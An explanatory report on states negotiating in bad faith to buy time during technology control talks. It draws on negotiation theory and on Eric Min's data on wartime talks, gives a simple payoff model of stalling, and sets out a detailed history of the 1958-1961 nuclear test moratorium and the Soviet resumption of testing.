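# Negotiating in bad faith to buy time in technology control talks

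## What it means to negotiate in bad faith to buy time

Negotiating in bad faith to buy time means taking part in talks for the sake of the delay they bring. When the talks concern limits on a technology, the delay lets a state or a company keep developing it. In March 1958, for instance, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain also stopped while the three negotiated a test ban treaty. The pause began seven months later, after many hurried tests, and lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a review of dealings between rival powers by CNA, an American research organisation.

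The Soviet government may have kept the talks going while it prepared new tests, or it may have wanted a treaty, lost hope of one it could accept, and gone back to testing. Both accounts fit that sequence of events, and a diplomat on the other side would have had trouble telling which was true. The same problem arises whenever one party accuses another of playing for time, as has happened in talks on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and, recently, on artificial intelligence.

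Stalling means keeping talks going to gain time, without wanting agreement on the terms currently available. A government may stall for two years and then sign gladly, once its own programme has matured or the other side has lowered its demands. Bad faith is a wider term that covers anyone who negotiates while intending not to agree, or not to keep the agreement. A state that signs promptly but plans to cheat acts in bad faith without having stalled.

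Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv (2013), in *False Negotiations*, studied this conduct in an experiment. They paired up 38 students, with one in each pair playing a government agency and the other a high-tech company negotiating an expansion plan. Some of the companies earned more by reaching an agreement. Others earned more by not reaching one, because the agency's director would soon leave and the successor was likely to be more lenient. These companies still had to keep the agency negotiating, since they got the worst result if it broke off talks and turned to a competitor. Nobody told the students what tactics to use, but those with a reason to delay obstructed the talks while pretending to cooperate. Nineteen pairs of students are weak evidence about foreign ministries, but the payoffs isolate the two things a party needs in order to stall, a reason to avoid the deal and a reason not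 to walk out.

A party avoids the deal because of its fallback, meaning what it can expect if the talks fail. Negotiation scholars call this the reversion outcome or the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Min, in *Words of War*, a study of negotiation in wartime, gives the example of an artist who would sell a painting for $500 but turns down $750, expecting to find a buyer at $1,000. If no other buyer appears, the fallback becomes an unsold painting, and $750 starts to look generous. A party that stalls expects its fallback to improve with time. A government two years from a working weapon is in that position, as long as the talks keep others from interfering in the meantime.

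### What stalling is easily mistaken for

A hard bargainer wants an agreement and holds out for a better one. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer counts seeking advantage among the regular purposes of arms talks, alongside disarmament and stability. One of the examples is the naval limits agreed between the world wars. The United States and Britain wanted a treaty, and they imposed a lopsided ratio on Japan of six to their ten.

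Refusing poor terms does not prove that a party is stalling. *Arms Control With and Without Agreements*, an American essay from the later Cold War, responds to complaints that the United States had ratified no nuclear arms agreement for more than a decade. It argues that any state can get an agreement if it yields enough to the other side. The argument is sound, but a stalling government could use it too. The difference is that a staller benefits from the delay itself, while a hard bargainer is harmed by it and accepts the harm in the hope of better terms. Even this distinction can be unclear, because a false negotiator who receives an unexpectedly good offer may decide to take it, as Glozman and colleagues note.

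Parties may also fail to agree because they honestly see the problem differently. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed for decades about verification, the means by which parties check that others keep to a limit. They can use inspectors on the ground, satellites, or instruments that detect the shock of an underground explosion. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), an American paper on the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, gives verification two purposes: to create confidence in the limits, and to guard against small breaches that could together change the military balance.

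From 1946 to 1970, Washington insisted on some form of on-site inspection, according to a study released by the NRO, the American agency that runs spy satellites. Moscow usually replied that inspection before complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, saw little reason to doubt that both governments meant what they said. The Americans thought a promise to disarm without controls was an empty gesture, while the Soviets thought controls without disarmament amounted to spying. Yet each could suspect the other of stalling. An American official could think the Soviets refused inspection because they had something to hide, and a Soviet official could think the Americans demanded it so that talks would fail. Each state could have held its position sincerely even though the position also suited it.

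Sometimes a government asks for more time because it wants an agreement but faces objections from its own legislators, generals or weapons laboratories. Scoville (1977) describes how such pressure shaped the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. To win wide support for the treaty, President Kennedy had to permit extensive underground testing, and similar considerations probably forced the Soviet leadership to do the same. Someone who knew only that both governments signed a test ban and kept testing might conclude that neither had been sincere. Scoville could say only "probably" about the Soviet side, and outsiders rarely see the internal disputes of a closed government. They are therefore more likely to attribute delay to domestic deadlock in a democracy and to deliberate stalling in a dictatorship, whatever the real cause.

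Negotiators can also switch between sincere bargaining and stalling during the same conflict. Min gives the example of the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. Their delegates failed to settle in July 1919, but were serious enough to plan another meeting in secret, under cover of Red Cross prisoner exchanges. When they met at Minsk thirteen months later, the battle for Warsaw was under way, and each side wanted to see how it would go. Both stalled by setting preconditions that they expected the other to reject. After Poland won the battle, the two governments negotiated sincerely again and signed a peace protocol in October 1920. Min therefore treats sincerity as a feature of a particular round of talks, not of the people or states conducting it. By that standard, the Soviet tests of September 1961 do not by themselves show that the offer of March 1958 was a trick.

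### Gains that come from the talks themselves

The classic account of why a party might negotiate without wanting an agreement is in Fred Iklé's *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), which draws on diplomatic records and interviews with more than fifty diplomats. Iklé, who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, defined negotiation as a process in which parties put forward explicit proposals "ostensibly" to reach agreement, as quoted by Min. The word "ostensibly" allows for parties that are pretending. Governments may negotiate to extend an existing arrangement, restore normal relations, redistribute something or create something new, all of which require an agreement. Iklé distinguished these aims from what he called side effects, which are gains that come from negotiating itself and do not require an agreement.

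Iklé lists six side effects: contact with the other side, a substitute for violence, intelligence, deception, propaganda, and influence on third parties. Some are harmless or even useful to everyone, as when two hostile governments keep meeting so that they can reach each other in a crisis. Intelligence is a familiar motive in business, where a firm may open negotiations only to learn about a competitor. Buying time can fall under more than one of these side effects. Meerts (2014), in *Diplomatic negotiation*, cites Iklé for the point that a state can use talks to prepare for war, or to hold off an attack until the other side no longer wants to launch it.

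Even a reluctant government has a reason to attend talks for propaganda, because refusing looks bad to parliaments, allies and foreign publics. These audiences may have only a vague idea of what the talks involve. Iklé wrote that governments negotiating to win their approval "value the act of negotiating as the Pharisee values prayer", meaning that they care about the ceremony rather than its purpose.

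Talks can also be aimed at third parties. Meerts gives the example of Louis XIV of France, who used peace talks to divide his enemies and went back to war once their coalition faltered. According to a Cold War paper on the Geneva nuclear and space talks, published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), Moscow similarly used those talks to split Western governments from one another. The paper is Western, but its criticism of the West is just as harsh. In its account, the talks soothed publics who wanted nuclear weapons gone, and the lack of an agreement spared those publics and their governments from deciding whether to trust the Soviets. On this account, both sides had reasons to keep meeting that did not depend on a treaty.

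Almost every negotiator gains some side effects from talks, so their presence proves little. Min calls talks "insincere" only when a party uses them primarily to obtain side effects. Such talks need not deceive the other party. In Min's account, Israel and the Arab states attended the 1991 Madrid peace conference without seeking or expecting peace because both needed to placate the United States, and both were content when it produced little. American labour law obliges employers and unions to bargain in good faith, but Min finds far fewer tools for preventing this sort of obstruction between states.

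### Why talks about technology are especially exposed

Min argues that an army can use a pause for talks to regroup and bring up supplies, so the war after failed talks may differ a good deal from the war before them. This is an objection to formal models of bargaining in war, which often treat negotiation as if it took no time and assume that, if talks fail, the war resumes exactly where it left off. The objection applies with more force to technology because, unlike a disputed border, a missile can change while diplomats discuss it. Engineers keep improving it unless the parties have agreed to pause work.

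Developing a weapon during the talks can also help a state get better treaty terms. Negotiators tend to set limits based partly on what each party already has or could soon build. Maurer notes that the naval ratio of ten to six reflected calculations of relative military and industrial strength. A state that expects to be stronger in two years therefore has a reason to delay a settlement even if it eventually wants one, because it would then have a better weapon and a stronger claim to keep it.

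Research is also easier to hide than deployment. Deploying a technology usually means making many copies of it, moving them and training people to use them, and a foreign government has a fair chance of noticing. It can observe a battleship during the years it spends in a shipyard, for example, or detect the tremors from a nuclear explosion. Research may need only a modest laboratory and a small staff, and much of the work may look like ordinary science or industry. A state can therefore keep to a visible limit on deployment while its scientists secretly prepare the next version. An honest state, meanwhile, has no easy way to show that its laboratories are idle, so an accusation of stalling is easy to make and hard to refute.

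### Before agreement, during a moratorium, after signature

Until the parties agree on something, only their own restraint limits them, and they can continue development openly. This was the case in the months of hurried tests between the Soviet declaration of March 1958 and the start of the testing pause. A party can also delay by ordinary means. In the border war of 1962, after Chinese troops had overrun a series of Indian outposts, China proposed an agreement to end the fighting. By Min's account, the Indian government spent weeks asking for technical clarifications, then renewed hostilities with remobilised troops. Requests for clarification are part of any serious negotiation, so a record of the meetings alone would hardly have revealed India's plans.

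A moratorium is a declared pause in an activity, often without a treaty or inspection. The standard example is the halt in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961. A party that keeps preparing during a moratorium can gain more than it could have before, because its rival has stopped and may be falling behind. But a government that pauses also has good reason to maintain readiness, the ability to resume quickly if the other side does. It might keep its test site in repair and its weapons scientists on the payroll. These measures protect a state against a partner who resumes without warning, but they also give a state that plans to resume first most of what it needs. An outside observer who sees a repaired test site therefore cannot tell from this whether the state is guarding against a resumption or planning one.

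After signing, a party that cheats gains the time between its first breach and the point when the others find out and respond. A breakout is a rapid or secret move past an agreed limit to gain an advantage in that interval. For example, a treaty might allow a country to keep a stock of uranium enriched only enough for power stations. If the country expels the inspectors and enriches the stock to weapons grade before anyone can stop it, it has broken out. The breach can also be slow and secret. Maurer records that Germany and Japan both cheated on the naval limits they had accepted between the wars. Showing that they had also negotiated in bad faith would require evidence of what they intended when they signed.

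## When stalling pays better than agreeing or leaving

A party to talks can accept the deal on offer, keep talking without intending to accept it, or walk out. Its best choice depends on what it can expect without a deal, which can change during the talks. Political scientist Eric Min builds the theory in *Words of War* on this point. In one of the book's examples, a union is deciding whether to strike for safer equipment. If the strike fails, the company may have replaced the workers, who would then not get their unsafe jobs back. If reporters are already covering the dispute, the company will find it harder to dismiss anyone, so the union can demand more.

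In Min's terms, a sincere negotiator talks to avoid having to use its fallback, but an insincere one often talks to improve that fallback. A government at war can do this by shifting blame for the fighting onto the enemy, or by using the time to rearm. During the Falklands War of 1982, Margaret Thatcher objected that Argentina could keep negotiating "on and on and on" while a British military response became more difficult. She gave in to mediators anyway, and later recalled "an almost intolerable pressure to negotiate for the sake of negotiation". The delay ended up helping Britain, whose reinforcements crossed the Atlantic during the talks and then retook the islands.

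### How outside pressure encourages insincere talks

Governments at war often avoid talks because asking for them looks weak. After Russia captured the fortress town of Plevna in December 1877, the Ottoman government appealed for peace. Five days later it sent a second note to explain that it was not a defeated state and still had two lines of defence.

Mastro and Siegel's *Talking to the Enemy* uses a formal model to show how strong this deterrent can be. One state must decide whether to open talks before its enemy can make an offer, and opening them does the state some harm, such as the risk that the enemy senses weakness and escalates. States that find the war most painful are the most willing to open talks. The enemy knows this, so it offers just enough to satisfy the least desperate state that would open them. That state gains nothing over fighting on and suffers the harm of opening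 talks, so it would have done better to stay silent. Once it drops out, the same reasoning applies to the next least desperate state, until none opens talks. The result holds however small the harm, unless some states are ready to capitulate. In a fuller version of the model, states do open talks when the enemy would find escalation too burdensome, or when they have already shown that they can withstand it.

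Outside pressure removes much of this deterrent. A government that accepts a mediator's invitation can present itself as respecting international opinion, so it looks less weak than one that asks for talks unprompted. Min argues that this helps both governments that want peace and those that only want time. The state of the fighting determines which motive prevails. A side that is plainly losing has little to gain from delay, but when the battles are inconclusive, both sides can believe that time favours them.

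Stalling can happen without either side fooling the other. During the first round of the Korean War armistice talks, both sides expected the war to turn their way and prepared for more fighting. A government that suspects stalling may still have reasons to talk. It may think there is a fair chance the enemy is serious, or that the enemy will gain little from a pause. It may also fear the consequences of refusing, or have already won most of what it wanted.

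### The evidence from two centuries of war

Min tested the theory on 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Using more than 350 sources, he recorded whether the two sides were negotiating on each of 36,834 days of war. He counted them as negotiating if official representatives exchanged or considered offers to end the fighting, directly or through a mediator, whether or not in good faith. He found 189 periods of talks, which took up 17 percent of the days. He also listed 1,708 battles and measured how lopsided the recent fighting was by the difference between the two sides' victories over the previous sixty days.

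Min could not observe what the negotiators intended, so he looked at who had brought about the talks. He called talks "internal" if the warring states sought them and "external" if they resulted mainly from outside pressure. Mediated talks can be either. Theodore Roosevelt arranged the 1905 conference that ended the Russo-Japanese War, but Min counted it as internal because Japan had quietly asked for Roosevelt's help.

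Of the 113 periods of internal talks, 38 (34 percent) ended the war, compared with only 11 of the 76 periods of external talks (14.5 percent). (The book's totals vary slightly, with 49 successful periods in one chapter and 52 in another.) The gap remained when Min allowed for factors such as the stakes, the balance of strength and the number of states involved. Internal talks multiplied the odds of the war ending by 11.8, and external talks by 2.8.

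Min uses 1945 as a dividing line because the United Nations and other post-war institutions made it much easier to press warring states to negotiate. Talks took place on 11 percent of war days before that year and 28 percent after it. The share of talks that came from outside pressure rose from 23 to 67 percent. An earlier article, *Talking While Fighting* (Min 2020), also found that talks after 1945 were more frequent and much less likely to signal the end of a war. How common talks appear depends on the definition. Mastro and Siegel, who require a willingness to talk directly and without preconditions, find that talks never emerged in almost 60 percent of wars between states since the Second World War.

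One objection is that mediators may choose the hardest wars, in which case external talks would fail more often however sincere the parties were. Min checked this against a record of 151 outside attempts at diplomacy between 1945 and 1999. Half came in the first third of a war, and they were no more frequent in wars with higher stakes or more participants. These findings make that explanation less likely, but they do not address another. Governments that want peace often arrange talks themselves, so internal talks may succeed simply because willing governments choose them. Outside pressure would then add many unsuccessful talks to the record without making any government less sincere.

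After 1945, each additional net battlefield victory in the previous sixty days roughly doubled the chance that ongoing talks would produce a settlement. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from an 18 percent increase to a fourfold increase. Before 1945, each such victory raised the chance by about 27 percent.

The most direct evidence on buying time comes from failed talks. Min compared the fighting in the sixty days before and after each failed round. Afterwards, the fighting tended to be more lopsided, usually in favour of the country that was originally attacked, and the results were closer to what the two sides' material strength would have predicted. The shift was largest after the first failed round. It did not appear when Min placed imaginary talks at random dates, which suggests that the passage of time alone does not explain it.

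A country under attack needs time to mobilise, and talks apparently help provide it. But honest talks that fail also provide time, so we can't tell from the shift why anyone negotiated. Another of Min's results fits the theory less well. The number of battles under way fell by 43 percent during internal talks but by only 6 percent during external ones, and the smaller fall can't be distinguished from no change. If external talks are more often a cover for regrouping, they seem to reduce the fighting surprisingly little.

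### What carries over to technology control

Two parts of the theory apply easily to technology control talks. A government's fallback can improve during talks, and outside pressure can bring reluctant governments to negotiate. Min also applies the theory to nuclear diplomacy and climate conferences, although he describes his prediction about climate talks as "considerably extrapolated".

Other parts of the theory depend on conditions specific to war. A government at peace usually risks little by agreeing to discuss arms limits, so the fear of looking weak does less to keep insincere parties away. Frequent news of defeats can push a government at war towards a settlement, whereas two governments with secret research programmes can each believe for years that they are ahead. Delay also does less harm, because a month of technology talks does not normally involve thousands of deaths. These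 differences suggest that stalling should be easier in technology talks than in war, but Min's data cannot be used to estimate how much easier.

Min's measure of success does not transfer well either. He treats talks that end a war as probably sincere, and the end of a war is easy to see. A state can sign a technology treaty while planning to break it, so a signature is weaker evidence of what the state intends. The 34 and 14.5 percent success rates are therefore not reliable estimates for arms control.

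### A simple model of the choice

The following model is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. Imagine a government that is developing a weapon while it negotiates over limits on it. It scores each of its options in arbitrary points:

- Agreeing now is worth A.
- Stalling for t months is worth B + gt − qL.
- Leaving openly is worth B + gt − S.

B is the value of the government's fallback today, and g is how much development adds to it each month. If other governments conclude that it is stalling, they impose a penalty L. The chance that this happens at some point during the talks is q, so the expected penalty is qL. A government that leaves avoids this risk but suffers a loss S from being blamed for ending the talks.

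Suppose A is 10, B is 6, g is 0.5, t is 12, L is 8 and S is 3. Twelve months of development add 6 points, raising the fallback to 12. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the expected penalty is 0.8, so stalling is worth 11.2. The table compares this case with one where the chance of exposure is 40 percent, and another where it stays at 10 percent but a freeze halves the monthly gain while the government remains in the talks.

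| Case | Agree | Stall | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of exposure, no freeze | 10 | 11.2 | 9 |
| 40% chance of exposure, no freeze | 10 | 8.8 | 9 |
| 10% chance of exposure, freeze halves g | 10 | 8.2 | 9 |

In the first case the government stalls. In the other two it does best to agree, though nothing about the deal has changed.

Without a freeze, stalling beats leaving whenever qL is smaller than S, however fast development goes. Pressure to attend talks raises S. If S doubled to 6, leaving would be worth only 6 points, but stalling would still be worth 11.2 and agreeing 10. The pressure would keep the government in the talks without bringing it any closer to signing, which matches Min's account of external talks.

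Stalling pays better than agreeing when the gain from delay, minus the expected penalty, exceeds what the deal offers over today's fallback (gt − qL > A − B). In the first case, the left side is 5.2 points and the right side is 4.

Making stalling unattractive does not guarantee an agreement, because the government may leave instead. Suppose the deal were worth only 8.5 points. Under the freeze, stalling would be worth 8.2 and leaving 9, so the government would leave and resume work at full speed.

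### Four ways to make stalling less attractive

The most direct way to make stalling less attractive is to slow development during the talks. With these numbers, a freeze that cuts the monthly gain by more than a fifth makes agreement the better choice. But a freeze slows only the work that it covers and that others can check. A deadline also reduces the value of stalling by limiting t, the length of the talks. If they could last only nine months, stalling would be worth 9.7 points.

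Min advises outsiders to be cautious about combining ceasefires with talks, but this advice does not apply to an interim freeze, which restricts development itself. A ceasefire stops the fighting but leaves both armies free to rearm. The closest parallel in technology talks would be suspending sanctions while development continued.

The other governments can also raise the chance of exposure. In the example, stalling becomes worse than agreeing once that chance passes 25 percent. Inspectors and satellites help if the stalling government is hiding work that it promised to stop. They help much less if it is developing the weapon openly and hiding only its lack of interest in a deal, which they can't observe. The other governments then have to judge its conduct in the talks and agree on that judgment firmly enough to act.

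Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. The consequences he considered were the reaction of world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military measures to restore the position that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé was writing about breaches of signed agreements, but the reasoning also applies to stalling, because exposing it is of little use unless consequences follow.

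In the model, merely restoring the earlier position may be too weak a response. If the others could take back all 6 points of gain but had only a 10 percent chance of catching the staller, the staller's expected loss would be 0.6 points. With the same chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 20 points to make agreeing the better choice. Min similarly recommends that outsiders threaten penalties large enough to cancel the gains from insincere talks. His example of economic pressure is the Suez Crisis of 1956, when the United States threatened Britain, France and Israel with sanctions. Heavy penalties are also dangerous, because the others may impose them on a government that honestly objects to the terms.

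Offering better terms avoids that danger. In the example, the government would sign if the deal were worth more than 11.2 points. The extra value could come from trade, technical help or security guarantees. A better offer may also satisfy a government that was never stalling. But a government that gets a better offer after a year of delay learns that delay works, as do any others watching.

### Limits of the model

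A real government does not know these numbers. It may expect to gain 0.5 points a month but gain only 0.3 after a series of failed tests. Stalling would then have been worth 8.8 points, and the government would have done better to take the deal. Min, too, calls insincere negotiation a gamble. During the 1974 Cyprus war, Greece dragged out ceasefire talks, hoping to win sympathy and prepare for more fighting, but Turkey resumed its advance two weeks later.

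The model also assumes that a government has one set of preferences. But a foreign ministry might value a deal at 12 points while the weapons laboratories value it at 7. If neither can overrule the other, the talks may drag on even though nobody has decided to stall.

Finally, the other side may be developing the weapon too. If a rival's progress weakens the government's position by 0.3 points a month, the net monthly gain from delay falls from 0.5 points to 0.2, and stalling is worth 7.6 points. Two rivals competing for a lead cannot both gain on each other, though both may expect to. They can both benefit from delay if they want different things from it. In Min's account, the United States and the Soviet Union both encouraged talks on reducing conventional forces in Europe during the 1970s while intending them to languish. Washington wanted to prevent military cuts by its allies, and endless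 talks could do that as well as a treaty.

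## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States and the Soviet Union also had reasons to keep talking about nuclear tests whether or not they reached a treaty. By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from the tests was alarming people around the world. In 1954 an American explosion in the Pacific, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of its crew. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history with a collection of declassified American documents, reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. President Eisenhower wanted the tests to stop, but he also saw propaganda value in offering to stop them, and told his advisers in 1954 that a moratorium could put the Russians "on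 the spot".

### How the pause began

The Soviet Union was the first to offer a halt, which it announced on 31 March 1958, days after completing its largest test series so far. Stopping then did little to hold back its weapons work, because scientists need time after a large series to study the results. The announcement also embarrassed the United States, which carried out a large series of its own that summer.

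The Soviet call for a test halt may have been sincere even if halting required little sacrifice. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the same case privately in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958), which urged the Chinese premier to support a halt. State Department analysts thought Moscow had a solid interest in a ban, which would require fairly little of it while keeping other countries from developing nuclear weapons. A ban would also help Moscow resist Chinese requests for them. Eisenhower's scientists, meanwhile, told him that a ban would suit the United States, which should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of 1958.

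Before deciding whether to join the halt, Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Khrushchev to ask scientists whether a ban could be policed. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. An explosion in the air can be detected by its pressure waves, radio signal and radioactive debris, but one deep underground may produce only a tremor, which can look like an earthquake.

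The Western scientists first calculated that policing underground explosions down to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) would take about 650 monitoring stations. The Soviet side proposed 100. The two sides then settled on a limit of five kilotons, for which the Western design needed 160 to 170 stations and the Soviet design 130. Shortly before the conference ended, the Soviet delegation accepted the Western figure. The network would identify at least 90 percent of tremors of that size. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the rest, perhaps as many as 100 a year.

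In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference that the CIA later declassified, Scoville took such concessions as evidence that the Soviets wanted agreement. After weeks of delay, they even accepted that aircraft carrying foreign observers might occasionally have to sample the air over Soviet territory. The Soviet government feared aerial spying, so this was a sensitive point, although a technical report did not commit it to anything.

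On 22 August, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty negotiations would begin, if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. John McCone, head of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, had objected that the talks were "likely to go on indefinitely". Khrushchev accepted the date for negotiations but not the moratorium, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, an official American history (Ogle, 1985). All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October. The Soviet Union carried out two more in the first days of November, after the Americans had stopped, and then stopped. The pause therefore rested on separate decisions by each government, and they had not agreed on a text defining what it covered or how it could end.

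### The dispute over underground tests

The experts had left open who would work at the monitoring stations and who could send inspectors to a suspicious site. In the treaty talks, the Soviet delegation wanted the host country to supply most of the staff and wanted a veto over inspections. The Americans insisted on inspections partly because they believed instruments alone could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. Eisenhower also valued inspections as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, so Soviet complaints about espionage had some basis.

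In January 1959 the Americans announced that new data from their underground tests had cast doubt on the experts' findings. Far more earthquakes than expected would be impossible to tell apart from explosions, so a treaty would need more inspections. The Soviet delegation called this a "diversion" that would only prolong the talks. Days later the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told a White House meeting that the change would look to the Soviets like "a breach of faith".

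The Soviets were right to challenge the numbers, because the US Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear tests had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. The office's work was so secret that other scientists took several years to find the mistake. The error was honest, but it looked like stalling and was useful to officials who wanted to resume testing. By November 1959, General Alfred Gruenther was telling the State Department that many people abroad thought the Americans were using the detection problem to get out of the negotiations.

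Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND research institute, argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavern. Hiding a ten-kiloton test would take a cavern of about a million cubic metres, which a panel of experts found impractical but could not rule out in theory. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told the president that a cavern might make a 100-kiloton explosion look like one of half a kiloton. Using the mistaken earthquake figures, he estimated that catching such tests would require inspecting about 1,715 tremors a year. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

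Some of the Soviet resistance was less honest. Harold Brown, an American scientist at the Geneva talks, reported in December 1959 that his Soviet counterparts accepted the theory of muffling in private but denied it in public sessions. Yet their government was also making concessions. In May, Khrushchev had suggested a fixed number of inspections each year that nobody could veto.

### From near agreement to deadlock

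On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the American moratorium would expire two days later. The United States would then be free to resume testing but would voluntarily hold off while negotiations continued.

The two sides came closest to a treaty the following spring. In February the United States proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, underwater and at high altitude, and on underground tests above about 20 kilotons, the smallest the planned network could adequately monitor. The Soviet Union accepted in March, provided both sides also paused smaller tests while they studied how to detect them. Eisenhower agreed to pause the smaller tests for a year. The leaders were to settle the number of inspections and the length of the pause at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed. In July the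 Soviets offered three inspections a year, while the Americans and British asked for twenty.

The Soviet position hardened in March 1961, when the Soviet delegation withdrew its earlier agreement to a single administrator for the inspection system. It now wanted a "troika" of one Soviet, one Western and one neutral official, who would all have to agree on major actions. This would have brought back the veto. Khrushchev said the United Nations' conduct in the Congo had taught him not to trust any single official, however neutral. In May the Americans and British lowered their request to twelve inspections, but the Soviets stayed at three. In June the Soviets told the West to accept both demands or merge the test ban with negotiations on general disarmament. President Kennedy had already told Khrushchev that a merger would prolong the uninspected pause in testing for several years.

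### Work that continued during the pause

The moratorium covered test explosions but not weapons design. In a December 1959 statement, Eisenhower openly reserved the right to continue weapons research, including "laboratory-type experiments". Two weeks later, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory began a secret series of very small nuclear experiments. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes them in detail.

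The laboratory had discovered that some weapons in the stockpile might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosive at a single point. To investigate, scientists detonated explosive around an amount of uranium or plutonium too small to react. They repeated this with slightly more material each time until they detected a nuclear reaction, and used the results to estimate how the full weapon would behave.

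Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments, and the Livermore weapons laboratory did a smaller number in Nevada. The largest nuclear energy release at Los Alamos was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound of high explosive, compared with about two million pounds for a one-kiloton test. Eisenhower approved the series on the understanding that it was "not a nuclear weapon test".

The experiments were far too small to prove a new weapon design, so they were not equivalent to the later Soviet tests. But they preserved some skills that the United States needed when it resumed testing, as Thorn and Westervelt acknowledge. The programme went almost unnoticed outside Los Alamos for more than a decade. A Soviet official who learned of it in 1960 would have had to rely on the Americans' own account of its purpose.

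The Americans were also preparing for full-scale tests by May 1961. AEC officials asked the laboratories for lists of devices to test, and in June they authorised work on tunnels in Nevada, charging it to a programme for detecting other countries' explosions. Ogle records that General Austin Betts, who oversaw the AEC's weapons work, warned that disclosure might suggest the United States was "not negotiating in good faith". Reporters who toured the test site in July published stories about the tunnels. By early August, Kennedy thought the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", but he worried about opinion at the United Nations. He ordered preparations for underground tests but put off the decision to carry them out.

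### The Soviet decision to resume

On 5 July 1961 Khrushchev told Chen Yi, China's deputy premier, that the Soviet leadership had already decided to resume nuclear testing, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (1961), a Soviet note of the meeting. He said the scientists would probably be ready in six weeks to two months. The government would announce the tests shortly beforehand and blame the "imperialists", and Chen was to keep the plan secret until then.

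Khrushchev expected the tests to put pressure on the West over Berlin, where he wanted to end the Western powers' occupation rights. He also expected them to produce a warhead that was either 50 percent more powerful for the same weight or light enough to travel several thousand kilometres further. He announced the decision to his weapons scientists at a Kremlin meeting that month. Only Andrei Sakharov, a leading bomb designer, openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Sakharov argued that new tests would achieve little technically and would harm international security.

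On 26 July, three weeks after the conversation with Chen, Khrushchev met Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he said that he was under strong pressure to test but had resisted "for the time being", and that resumption was "a question of the future". This was untrue. He was much more candid about the treaty, telling McCloy that he did not expect agreement in Geneva and that the Soviet Union would not sign.

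On 28 August the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, presented new proposals in Geneva, and the Soviets rejected them at once. The same day, Soviet radio warned aircraft to stay out of an area over Siberia. The Soviet government announced on 31 August that it would resume testing, and it set off the first explosion on 1 September. Soviet scientists carried out 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them over a megaton (a million tons of TNT). Burr and Montford put the largest, on 30 October, at 50 megatons, while the foreword to Ogle's history gives 63.

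It is harder to establish when the preparations began. John Foster of the Livermore laboratory wrote in the foreword that there was "every evidence of careful and deliberate preparation", but he had urged Kennedy that August to resume testing. Kennedy believed that the Soviets had been preparing throughout the Geneva negotiations, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. The conversation with Chen proves only that the decision was made at least eight weeks before the tests began. The designs must have taken longer, and Khrushchev told McCloy that many inventions had accumulated and needed testing. But American laboratories had also continued to design weapons.

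### How long the Americans took to respond

The United States carried out an underground test on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. Kennedy had wanted it to be larger than the Soviet test, which yielded about 100 kilotons or more, but the AEC could not arrange that so quickly, and the American test yielded 2.6 kilotons. The United States did not resume testing in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union did.

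Part of the delay came from lost readiness. The United States had dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific after 1958. Within a year of the pause, many of the testing experts at Los Alamos had moved to other work. On 30 June 1961, five days before Khrushchev spoke to Chen, the Americans disbanded the military task force that had run the Pacific tests.

Kennedy's caution also slowed the return to atmospheric testing. In October 1961 the AEC's new chairman, Glenn Seaborg, advised him to approve atmospheric tests while the Soviet series was still drawing criticism. Kennedy authorised preparations but put off the final decision for months, and in April he was still looking for a way to avoid the tests. The Americans could therefore have resumed in less than the eight months they took if they had put speed first.

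The military gains from the Soviet series seem to have been real but limited. Khrushchev boasted in a speech reported by Time magazine that the Soviet Union had perfected bombs of 50 and 100 megatons. American and British experts agreed in December 1961 that the United States was still ahead overall. They thought that if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere, the Soviet Union could take the lead in two or three years, especially in weapons for destroying incoming missiles. The following April, a group of American analysts judged a Soviet breakthrough unlikely, though they saw political and psychological gains from the tests.

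### How strong the charge of bad faith is

Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had prepared to test "while we were at the table negotiating". The charge is well founded for July and August 1961. The Soviet delegation stayed in Geneva for eight weeks after its government had decided to test, and Khrushchev lied to McCloy about the decision. But Khrushchev said openly that he would not sign a treaty, so the talks hid the coming tests, not his opposition.

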